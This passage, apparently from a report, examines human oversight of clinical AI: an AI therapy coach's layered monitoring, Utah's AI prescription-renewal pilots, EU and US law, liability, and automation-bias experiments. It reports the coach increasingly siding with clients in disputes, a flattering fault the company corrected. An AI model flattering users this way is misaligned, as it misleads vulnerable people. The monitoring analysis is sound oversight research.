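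The nurse's sample takes time to become reliable. Over 30 days, the flags would miss 60 problems, and there would still be about a 5% chance that the sample contained none of them.

### An AI coach and 350,000 conversations

Scult and colleagues describe an AI coach offered by Grow Therapy, an American company that connects patients with therapists. Clients can talk to the coach between sessions, and it held 352,649 conversations in about ten months, or more than 1,100 a day. Reading them all at three minutes each would take nearly 60 hours a day.

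The company instead uses three layers of oversight. In the first, before release, psychologists write the coach's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medication or handle a crisis. The company then tests the coach on simulated clients, one of whom asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that he is taking more medication than his doctor prescribed.

In the second layer, a separate LLM reads each message from the client while the coach writes its reply. If it detects a serious danger, such as active suicidal thoughts, it pauses the conversation, displays a crisis line and notifies the client's therapist, who decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off.

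In the third layer, another LLM scores every conversation. Psychologists and social workers then read a selection that favours conversations with safety events, low scores or unusual length, along with a random sample of the rest.

The reviewers found faults that would have been hard to spot from a single transcript. The safety model was sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis services unnecessarily, so the company adjusted its thresholds. The coach also tended to side with the client in disputes with other people, increasingly as a conversation went on. The company shortened the coach's memory of earlier conversation, and the coach's scores for this fault improved.

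The results are less clear on how many problems the flags catch. Reviewers confirmed low quality in flagged conversations at about four times the rate in unflagged ones. Scult and colleagues say the flags captured a "substantial proportion" of the problems but give no figure. In the example of 400 calls, a fourfold difference would put only about 31% of the problems in the flagged tenth, which is 2 or 3 of the 8 rather than 6. The flags may catch serious dangers better than they catch poor conversations, but the fourfold figure doesn't show that.

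Three of the five authors work for Grow Therapy, a fourth advises it and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They did not compare their arrangement with one in which clinicians read everything, so their claim that full review may reduce safety relies on the older vigilance research. They also use human-on-the-loop oversight with people who may be suicidal, although Kandikatla and Radeljić would reserve it for low risks.

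No nurses took part in the review. Nurses who supervise telephone agents could use the same method, but their patients may need help sooner. The coach's clients already have a therapist and use the coach for support between sessions, whereas a patient just home from surgery may be bleeding, and a reviewer who reads the transcript the next day would be too late to help.

### Utah's prescription renewals

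Grow Therapy's clinicians keep reviewing conversations for as long as the coach is in use. Utah, by contrast, planned to withdraw most human review of prescription renewals in stages. Since January 2026, Doctronic has used AI there to process renewals for people with chronic conditions. The AI may renew about 190 drugs that a clinician has already prescribed, but it may not start a new drug, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

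Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes three stages of oversight for Doctronic's AI prescription renewals. Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything reaches a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. In the last stage, the AI replaces professional judgement, since it works alone and calls a clinician only when its own rules require it.

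TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports on the pilot's first five months, when physicians still reviewed every recommendation. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, they wanted more information first, such as a laboratory result. The AI referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals too cautious. In 1,000 cases, the AI would therefore have issued about 65 renewals that a physician wanted to delay, and made about 87 referrals that a physician thought unnecessary.

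The physicians based their decisions on the information the AI had gathered, so they had little chance of noticing if it failed to ask about a symptom. The 91% may therefore overstate how often the renewals were appropriate. The physicians also worked for Doctronic. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the sample was small and that the state has begun an independent review.

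In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record from an in-person provider. That record would give a reviewing physician some facts that did not come from the AI.

A review of 250 requests can also miss rare but dangerous errors. If the AI made a dangerous error in 1.2% of renewals, there would still be about a one-in-twenty chance that the first 250 contained none, and the physicians would then have no reason to delay the next stage. With 1,250 reviews, an error rate of about 0.24% would have the same chance of going undetected. That rate may be low enough for an asthma inhaler but too high for a drug that is dangerous when a patient's kidneys are failing.

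Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend its pilot of AI prescription renewals. Perrone (2026) reports in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that the board's members had learned of the pilot from the news and that none of the five AI specialists who oversee it is a doctor. The board argued that a renewal is also a chance to look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Similarly, a nurse who takes a pulse by hand can notice clammy skin.

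HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that the state kept the pilot but removed two drugs from the list. Nonalgorithmic cites later data showing that the AI completed fewer than 600 of the 2,317 requests it received between January and September. That is about a quarter, compared with 72% in the earlier results, though the two figures may count different things. Doctronic claims 97% agreement with physicians and no adverse events.

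In a newer pilot, Nolla Health uses AI to prescribe acne creams. The company met the licensing board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the prescription reviews. Physicians review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out. They review the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly, after they have gone out, and from then on check at least 10% once a month.

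A monthly 10% check gives any one patient little protection, because nobody reviews nine out of ten prescriptions. It is better at finding recurring faults. If the AI wrote 1,000 prescriptions a month and 10 shared the same fault, a 10% check would include at least one of them about 65% of the time. This may be enough for creams whose main risks are redness or peeling.

Both pilots use physicians as reviewers, so they don't show how well nurses would do the job. They are still relevant to nursing because nurses in many clinics process renewals under a physician-approved protocol.

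### What the software has to provide

Supervision is harder when a system doesn't show what its output is based on. UC Davis Health in California tried BioButton, a sensor worn on the chest, in its bone marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse there and a union representative, told Scientific American that the device's alerts reported changes in vital signs without specifics, and that she often followed up on alarms without finding a problem. The hospital decided not to adopt the device because the alerts offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

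An alert such as "breathing rate up from 14 to 19 since yesterday" would give the nurse something to check. Likewise, each statement in an AI summary could link to the chart entry that supports it. The links would not show what the summary left out, so the nurse would still need time to look through the chart.

An explanation can also mislead. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that many explanations are approximations that software produces after the model makes its prediction, and that different methods can give contradictory explanations of the same result. A persuasive explanation may make a nurse trust a wrong score more. The review favours identified sources, a clear display of uncertainty and fixed rules for escalation. Displaying uncertainty is useful only if the stated uncertainty matches how often the system is wrong. If a model reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the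 time, the display encourages nurses to rely on the model too much.

Patients also need to know that they are talking to software, partly because they may otherwise mention a new symptom and assume that hospital staff now know about it. Grow Therapy's developers instruct the coach to acknowledge that it is an AI and to refer clients to their own therapist when a question is beyond its role. Mount Sinai's promotional cutouts, by contrast, show its telephone agent Sofiya as a life-size woman in scrubs, which could lead patients to mistake the agent for a nurse.

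### What the overseer needs

Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer can intervene only if she understands when action is needed and has enough control, time, resources and motivation to act. A hospital can check for each of these conditions before it relies on a nurse's supervision.

Power to intervene means the nurse can change or stop an output without first having to persuade someone else. Hart could override the sepsis alert only by defying a charge nurse. Kandikatla and Radeljić want overseers to have the authority to challenge a system. Some nurses have sought that authority through union contracts.

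A supervisor needs access to relevant facts from outside the system. A nurse supervising a telephone agent needs to check the transcript or recording and the patient's chart, and sometimes to call the patient. Each of these steps takes longer than reading the agent's summary.

A hospital can test whether it allows enough time to review AI outputs by multiplying the number of outputs by the minutes a proper check takes. If the total is 20 hours and the rota allows two, the nurse can't review everything, even if policy requires it. The hospital then has to choose which outputs go unread or leave that choice to the nurse.

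Giving reviewers a motive to challenge the software is harder. If managers praise nurses for clearing the queue and question every override, nurses will find it easier to agree with the software. Doctronic's physicians may face a similar conflict, because frequent disagreement could delay their employer's progress to the next stage. A hospital could reduce this pressure by having someone independent examine a sample of both overrides and approvals.

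How much an overseer needs also depends on what the hospital expects of her. Gaube and colleagues describe three goals for oversight, from least to most ambitious. The first is handover, in which she takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next is error detection, in which she must notice wrong outputs that the system presents as normal. The most ambitious is synergy, in which she and the system together do better than either would alone. A nurse who corrects more errors than she introduces improves on the system's performance, but she achieves synergy only if she also does better with the system than without it.

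### What the law requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or a maximum number of cases per person. A hospital could therefore assign 400 transcripts to a nurse who is well trained and able to stop the system.

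The EU has postponed these duties. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the new dates, set by a regulation that took effect in July 2026. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include software for emergency triage, must comply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, a category that covers most AI-enabled medical devices, has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The review also warns that someone could satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement by countersigning a recommendation without reading it.

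American federal law addresses human oversight through the definition of a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision-support software for health professionals does not count as a device. One condition is that the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on the software. In January 2026, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on this exemption to be more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation, but it kept the condition about independent review.

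The condition applies to what the software displays and does not require a hospital to give the nurse time to read it. The exemption also excludes software that advises patients directly or analyses medical images.

Doctronic deals directly with patients, but AP's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene in Utah. The state waived the rule that only licensed professionals may prescribe. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that the state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to its contract.

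Oregon passed a law reserving the title "nurse" for humans after "AI nurses" began making postoperative calls to patients, according to HCN. The law reduces the risk that patients mistake an AI agent for a nurse, but it does not require a human nurse to supervise the calls.

### Liability and blame

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that a clinician who uses AI may be liable for following a wrong recommendation, and also for rejecting a right one. The review cites a September 2026 opinion article by Daniel Sokol, who reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims for the National Health Service (NHS) in England, has received its first claims that identify AI as a possible factor in harm, though this leaves open whether AI caused any of it. The doctors' regulator has also received referrals about misuse of AI.

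English courts will probably judge such cases by existing rules. *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the law firm Clyde & Co's commentary on guidance by legal experts, concludes that the *Bolam* test still applies. Under this test, a professional is not negligent if a responsible body of peers would have acted the same way. The test is hard to apply when nurses have not yet settled how thoroughly to check an AI summary. If most nurses skim it, skimming might become the accepted standard, although a court can reject a common practice that has no logical basis.

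NHS Resolution tells clinicians to check an AI result before making a decision, as they would any other test result, and to document their reasons for following or overriding it. These records would help a court and show the hospital why nurses disagree with a system. But at 30 seconds per alert, recording reasons for the 135 alerts in the earlier example would take more than an hour.

NHS nurses have some financial protection because NHS Resolution's schemes cover staff who use AI in patient care, even in unapproved ways. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence. NHS Resolution expects patients to bring claims against the NHS organisation far more often than against the developer. Clyde & Co adds that an NHS trust has a non-delegable duty of care, so it remains responsible for a patient's care when it uses AI to provide part of it.

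The Medical Protection Society, which defends clinicians against claims, says the law does not clearly define AI systems as products, so a patient may find it hard to hold the developer liable. New Law Journal's *Medics ring alarm on hidden clinical negligence cost of AI* reports the society's warning that clinicians risk absorbing all the legal responsibility for a defective system. The society has an interest in limiting claims against its members, but NHS Resolution also sees a risk for hospitals. It advises hospitals to make sure that manufacturers have enough indemnity cover and that contracts set out how to recover costs from manufacturers.

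Even when the hospital pays, the nurse may still face a disciplinary hearing or a complaint to her regulator. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that putting a person in the loop can create a "moral crumple zone". The clinician absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision. Gaube and colleagues also warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

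If a nurse has two hours to read 400 transcripts and misses a patient who was bleeding, the record will show that the transcript was in her queue, but it may not show that the hospital gave her time to read only 40. Supporters of human oversight can reply that the hospital should give her more time and authority rather than remove her. But until it does, her oversight protects the hospital and the developer more than it protects the patient.

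Utah's two pilots deal with responsibility differently. When Doctronic's AI reaches its final stage, no clinician will review most renewals. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to the same standard as a physician. However, Michelle Mello of Stanford said in *JAMA Health Forum* that the contract is unclear about the company's accountability if errors injure patients. Nolla's chief executive says each of its prescriptions will carry a clinician's name, although no person writes the prescription.

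## Experiments that give clinicians wrong advice

A nurse who misses a system's error may face a disciplinary hearing, but a careful colleague might have missed it too. To study how often clinicians miss such errors, researchers prepare cases whose answers they know and attach a recommendation to each, making some recommendations wrong on purpose. They measure over-reliance by how much worse clinicians do with the wrong advice than they would have done without it.

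Researchers plant errors because real ones can be too rare to study in a single session. If a system has a 1% error rate, an experiment with 40 cases would often contain no real errors.

These experiments help estimate the share of a system's errors that a supervisor corrects, which partly determines whether supervision reduces errors. Most participants have been physicians judging images or written cases on a screen, so the findings apply more directly to a nurse reviewing telephone transcripts than to one at the bedside.

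### Twenty-seven radiologists and 12 wrong suggestions

Dratsch and colleagues published the best-known of these experiments in 2023, and *Augmentation or erosion?* describes it in detail. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image had a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The product did not exist, and the researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves. They made the first ten correct so that the radiologists would trust the system, and made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

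| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did almost equally well when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, experience made a large difference, though even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. A hospital that watched its staff work with a reliable system would therefore have trouble telling who could catch an error.

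The 60-point gap among inexperienced radiologists probably overstates the harm, because the experiment compared right suggestions with wrong ones and had no unaided readings. Suppose these radiologists would have rated 65% of the images correctly on their own. The wrong suggestions would then have lowered their accuracy by about 45 points, and the right ones would have raised it by about 15. The radiologists also knew that no woman's care depended on their answers.

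### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Nursing bodies' main remedy for over-reliance is AI literacy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

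Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model that is now more than two years old. Half the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the answers for the quality of the diagnosis, the evidence and the proposed next steps.

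Physicians who received unchanged advice scored 84.9% on average, and those whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with the errors.

Those averages include the three cases in which both groups had the same advice. If the two groups did equally well on these, the difference in the other three would be about 28 points rather than 14. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger still.

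The physicians had more than 12 minutes per case, which is more than four times the three minutes per call available to the nurse who has two hours to review forty calls. They were free to ignore the advice but were still misled, so a course of this kind is not enough protection by itself. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison.

A follow-up trial suggests that a warning works better when it is specific to the case. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians judged six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations again contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark test and, for each case, an accuracy rating averaged from three other LLMs and shown with a red, amber or green light.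 This group scored 7.6 points higher than the group without the warnings, though the confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9.

The lights may work less well outside an experiment. The researchers wrote serious errors into one model's answers, and other models could probably recognise many of them. When a model errs because the case is unusual or the record is incomplete, other models reading the same record may make the same mistake, and the light would be green beside a wrong answer.

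### Mistakes the model makes itself

Researchers can avoid that problem by using a real model and waiting for it to make mistakes. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) did this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They used CORA, an LLM that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians in dermatology from 21 countries each worked through 16 multiple-choice questions. They answered each question alone, then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported that answer, and could change their own.

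With CORA, the 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They changed 110 wrong answers to right ones and 23 right answers to wrong ones. Only one physician did worse with CORA than without it.

The published counts also make it possible to work out whether the physicians improved on CORA:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's final answer right | 577 | 31 |
| Physician's final answer wrong | 67 | 61 |
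| Total | 644 | 92 |

The physicians corrected 31 of CORA's 92 errors. But they also gave a wrong final answer 67 times when CORA was right, mostly because they had started with a wrong answer and did not accept the correction. CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, about five points more than the physicians who used it. At these rates, their review would have reduced errors only if CORA had been wrong more than about 24% of the time.

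This result comes from exam questions and may overstate the model's performance, because Chanda and colleagues took the questions from public sets that could have been in its training data. A version of CORA built on the same family of models scored 62.2% on open-ended questions from newer case reports, although the different format makes the two scores hard to compare. The physicians could not examine patients either, so they had no chance to notice information that CORA lacked.

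The citations had opposite effects on safety depending on whether CORA was right. In 48 decisions, a physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. When the physician thought that none of the sources supported CORA's answer, she kept her own in 23 of 25 decisions. When she thought that at least one did, she kept it in only 8 of 23. Nobody assigned the citations at random, and a physician who already found the wrong answer convincing may have read the source more generously. Still, a nurse who opens the source of an AI summary and finds a passage that looks relevant may stop checking.

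A model can also err by leaving out the right answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, gave 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital five cases each of rare blood diseases, along with ten possible diagnoses from ChatGPT-o1. When the list left out the right diagnosis, the physicians' answers often failed to improve and sometimes got worse. Getting worse is the more serious outcome, because a physician who was already wrong loses some time, but one who abandons the right diagnosis harms the patient's chances.

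### Why the rates differ so much

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in view. In about 38 of the 560 pairs of estimates, the expert was right alone but wrong with the AI, an automation bias rate of 7%. The researchers note that earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6% to 11%.

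Seven per cent sounds far less alarming than a fall from 79.7% to 19.8%, but the two figures are not on the same scale. The pathologists' rate counts changes as a share of all assessments, including the many in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The radiologists' figures cover only the images with wrong suggestions. The choice matters a great deal even within one study, as the CORA results show:

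| What the researchers could count | Result |
|---|---|
| Right-to-wrong changes among all decisions | 23 of 736 (3%) |
| Right-to-wrong changes among answers that were right at first | 23 of 521 (4%) |
| Right answers abandoned when CORA was wrong | 17 of 48 (35%) |
| The same, when the physician thought a source supported CORA | 15 of 23 (65%) |

A vendor could truthfully report that its system misled physicians in 3% of decisions, and a critic could truthfully report 65%. For a hospital, the 35% is the most useful of the four, because it can be combined with the hospital's own estimate of how often the system is wrong. (Six of the 23 changes happened when CORA was right, so its errors do not explain them.)

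The mammography result shrinks in the same way when it is calculated over all ratings. The 60-point gap for inexperienced radiologists applied to only 12 of 40 images, so even if the whole gap consisted of right answers lost to wrong suggestions, those losses would make up 18% of their ratings. For very experienced radiologists, the figure would be 11%. Both are still higher than the pathologists' 7%, but no longer by a factor of eight.

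Relative figures also cause confusion. Rosbach and colleagues cite a pooled estimate that wrong advice makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely. Clinicians who would otherwise get 20 cases in 100 wrong would therefore get about 25 wrong. The inexperienced radiologists got about 20 in 100 wrong with good suggestions and about 80 with bad ones.

The share of wrong advice also differed between experiments, at 30% in the main part of the mammography experiment, 50% for the misled group of AI-trained physicians and 12.5% for CORA. More wrong advice gives participants more chances to be misled, which raises any rate calculated over all decisions. It may also make them suspicious and therefore more careful, so a high share of wrong advice could either exaggerate or hide the problem.

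The difficulty of the cases matters because wrong advice can make a clinician's answer wrong only if it was right before. In 44 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong, the physician was already wrong. On very easy cases, most people will notice bad advice. Wrong advice should therefore do the most damage on cases that clinicians usually get right but aren't certain about. Researchers who choose such cases will find a larger effect than those who don't.

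Clinicians also defer more when advice is hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of medical education. A nurse can check a fast-pulse alert in half a minute by taking the patient's pulse. But to check a score that gives a patient a 30% risk of returning to hospital within a month, she has to estimate the risk herself. A physician checking an LLM's diagnosis has to do much of the reasoning that the LLM was supposed to save.

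### When the system flags nothing

The wrong suggestions in these experiments led mainly to errors of commission. Errors of omission are harder to notice because there is no suggestion for the clinician to disagree with.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2026 study by Taib and colleagues in which ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations, with and without AI prompts, while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. On the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% alone and 39% with the AI. Their gaze changed only when the prompts were wrong. The study was small and included far more AI errors than a real screening clinic would see, but the drop in sensitivity is large and matches Skitka's result with students on the flight task.

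A loss of this size need not make a system harmful overall. Suppose an AI misses 10 cancers in 100. Readers using it find 4 of those 10 instead of about 7, so they miss about 3 more cancers. The AI offsets this loss if it raises their sensitivity on the other 90 by about 4 percentage points.

The calculation is much less favourable when a system misses many cases. Epic's sepsis model missed about 67 of every 100 episodes. If the absence of an alert made nurses 10 percentage points less likely to recognise sepsis in those 67 patients, they would miss about 7 more. To compensate, the alerts would have to raise recognition among the other 33 by about 20 points. The 10-point drop is an assumption; the drop among the breast-screening readers was 32 points. A hospital that evaluates such a model by checking whether nurses respond to its alerts would not detect the extra missed cases, because they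 occur in patients who never had an alert.

### Experience, confidence and time pressure

Experience partly protected the radiologists, and the more experienced pathology experts also relied less on the AI's estimates. In a 2025 radiography experiment, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback reduced accuracy by 4.8 percentage points among all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

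But experienced clinicians may also gain less from good advice. In the study of rare blood diseases, the LLM significantly improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. With seven physicians at each level, the study could easily have missed a small benefit for specialists. If the pattern holds for nurses, newly qualified nurses would have the most to gain from a decision aid but be the least able to supervise it. A hospital that relies on junior nurses to catch the software's errors at night should not assume that they will do as well as senior nurses.

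Clinicians' confidence is a poor guide to whether AI is helping them. Pathologists who were confident in their own unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. One explanation is that agreeing with the AI made them feel confident. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) reports a similar problem among 185 medical students, who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Of these, 65 became more accurate and 26 became less accurate, and both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. The students could tell that the AI had influenced them, but not reliably whether it had helped.

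This makes questionnaires a weak way to measure over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied mainly on participants' own reports.

Time pressure had a less obvious effect. Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit for half of the images. The pathologists did not move from right to wrong more often under the limit, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. A measure called the weight of advice helps to explain how both can be true:

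weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a nurse puts a patient's risk of deteriorating at 20% and the system puts it at 60%. If she revises her estimate to 40%, she has moved halfway towards the system's, so the weight is 0.5. If she is in a hurry and moves to 48%, the weight is 0.7. If the true risk is 20%, either revision is one error, but the second is larger.

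The pathologists gave the AI's estimate nearly as much influence as their own, and more when time was short. By comparison, people move about 30% of the way towards advice in typical experiments, and general practitioners in a study of cancer risk moved about 54%. Moving halfway (a weight of 0.5) is sensible if the two estimates are independent and equally good, but it is a mistake when the nurse has information that the system lacks, such as that the patient is clammy.

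Time pressure increased reliance on automation in some experiments outside medicine and reduced it in others. The pathology result also comes from a few minutes of timed work, so it can't show what happens when a nurse is eleven hours into a night shift with six patients and a queue of alerts.

### The same advice from a person

Clinicians follow bad advice from people too. In a 2021 experiment, Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same incorrect advice but attributed it to an AI system in some cases and to a human expert in others. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the advice reduced diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount under both labels.

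This weakens the claim that AI is uniquely persuasive, at least when the wording is identical. It also means that replacing the software with a second nurse would not remove the problem, because a nurse who hears a colleague's answer first may follow it. This is partly why hospitals already ask for *independent* double checks of high-risk drugs.

A faulty model can still harm many more patients than a colleague who misreads one patient's insulin order. If the model handles kidney disease incorrectly, it may give every nurse in the hospital the same wrong advice about every patient with the disease until someone discovers the fault.

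### Nursing students and nurses

*Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) reports a large experiment on nursing judgement. It evaluated three AI tools for recognising imminent emergencies, which combined recommendations and explanations in different ways. More than 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses judged ten cases from the records of past patients, according to the *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) from TDAI, a data institute at Ohio State University.

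In a simulation of remote patient monitoring, participants judged how likely each patient was to need urgent care. *Study offers insights on using AI in health care*, from AONL, an American organisation of nurse leaders, reports that the more accurate predictions improved their performance by 50% to 60%. Their performance fell sharply when a prediction was inaccurate.

So the basic pattern holds for people trained in nursing and for judgements about deterioration. In Ohio State's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings*, Morey concludes that people and AI together have to be able to "cope with a poor-performing AI algorithm". A hospital that tests only the algorithm will not find out whether its nurses can do that.

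The experiment included only twelve experienced nurses, too few to measure how far experience protects them, and the mammography results suggest that it could matter a lot. The findings also may not apply to medication or wound care, where a nurse may have a second source of information in the order, the label or the wound itself.

The remote setting also matters, because participants saw the patient only through data, as a nurse in a central monitoring room does. A ward nurse can also look at the patient and talk to him. Unlike the radiologists, who looked at the same image as the AI, she therefore has other evidence against a falsely reassuring score. Whether she acts on it is a separate question, as Adam Hart's dispute with his charge nurse suggests.

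Liu and colleagues describe a second experiment, a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals. They do not name the participants' professions, but nurses may have been included. Wrong AI advice reduced accuracy to well below what participants achieved unaided. Correct advice reportedly made an accurate decision ten times as probable, which is possible only if participants were right no more than 10% of the time without help, so the figure probably refers to odds. For someone who is right half the time, a tenfold increase in the odds raises accuracy to about 91%.

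### From prepared cases to a ward

When researchers assign wrong advice at random and otherwise treat the groups alike, a lower score in the misled group is good evidence that the advice caused the difference. The same method can test whether the effect differs between junior and senior clinicians, or between one display and another. It cannot show how many patients are harmed by over-reliance in practice, because the researchers decide how often the system is wrong.

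The radiography results show how much depends on that choice. Wrong feedback lowered participants' accuracy by 4.8 points, and right feedback raised it by 13.4. If both effects stayed the same at every error rate, the AI would improve average accuracy as long as it was right more than about 26% of the time. For students, who lost 9.6 points and gained 13.0, the threshold would be about 42%. Many tools would exceed both thresholds. But accuracy counts every mistake equally, and the effects probably change with the error rate, since people may check a system less after seeing it succeed hundreds of times than after using it for an hour.

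Participants in an experiment also lack some of the protections of real work. A nurse on a ward can repeat a measurement, ask a colleague or check on the patient again in twenty minutes, and she knows that a real person will suffer if she is wrong. But participants have no other patients to look after, and they may suspect that the researchers are trying to trick them. Some of these differences make participants more likely than nurses on a ward to follow wrong advice and others make them less likely, so the results don't reliably set an upper or lower limit on how often nurses would follow it.

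Most researchers have not followed clinicians for long. Strong and colleagues found that 88 of the 140 studies they reviewed were about diagnostic interpretation, and that researchers usually measured short-term performance on a task rather than what happened to patients.

Some evidence from practice shows clinicians following errors that researchers had not planted. *Black Box Warning*, an article on LLMs in infectious disease care, cites a study of automated heart tracings that wrongly indicated atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in about a quarter of cases, and in 10% the error led to unnecessary treatment with heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

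## Experiments that compare clinicians, AI and the two together

AI advice can mislead clinicians when it is wrong, even if it helps them in many more cases. To find out whether it helps overall, researchers compare clinicians who use an AI system with clinicians who don't. A more demanding design also tests the AI alone on the same cases.

The third score matters to the choice between augmentation and replacement. If clinicians with AI beat both the AI alone and clinicians alone, removing the clinician would lower accuracy. If they beat clinicians alone but score below the AI alone, involving the clinician lowered accuracy on those cases. A hospital that keeps clinicians in charge needs another reason, such as what they notice at the bedside or the need for someone to be accountable.

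Many studies that compare clinicians with and without AI don't report how the AI did alone. Strong and colleagues found 67 such studies of diagnosis, and only 36 included that result. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the relevant question is whether physicians do better with AI than without it, and that contests between AI and physicians encourage a misleading story about replacement. That is reasonable for a hospital deciding whether to buy a tool for its staff, but it assumes that the staff should stay in charge, which is in dispute.

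The AI's score on a written case partly reflects human work, because somebody has already examined the patient and selected the facts that matter.

### Four trials with physicians

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a late-2023 experiment in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4 and 74% for those with only conventional references. The confidence interval for the difference ranged from 4 points lower with GPT-4 to 8 points higher. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

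The physicians gained almost nothing from a tool that outscored them by a wide margin. One proposed explanation is that they weren't used to prompting an LLM, and about a third had never used generative AI. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* cautions that the comparison with GPT-4 alone was exploratory and that the trial did not identify overconfidence as the cause. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this the only randomised trial of open-ended diagnostic reasoning, but others had already appeared when the review came out in October 2026.

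A 2025 trial, which first appeared as *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested how well physicians decide what to do next for a patient. Ninety-two physicians each had five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it and took about two minutes longer per case. The physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone.

Such decisions depend on the patient's circumstances. For the same lump in the lung, the right choice may be an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to come back, and a scan some weeks later for one who is wary of surgery. Planning nursing care also depends on the patient's circumstances, so the result may apply to nurses a little better than those of the diagnostic trials do.

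*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better-designed tool would close the gap that Goh's trial had found. Between December 2024 and January 2025, 70 American physicians used a version of GPT-4 instructed to produce its own analysis, set out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician, and criticise each diagnosis. Some physicians read the AI's analysis before giving their own (AI-first), and others answered before they saw it (AI-second).

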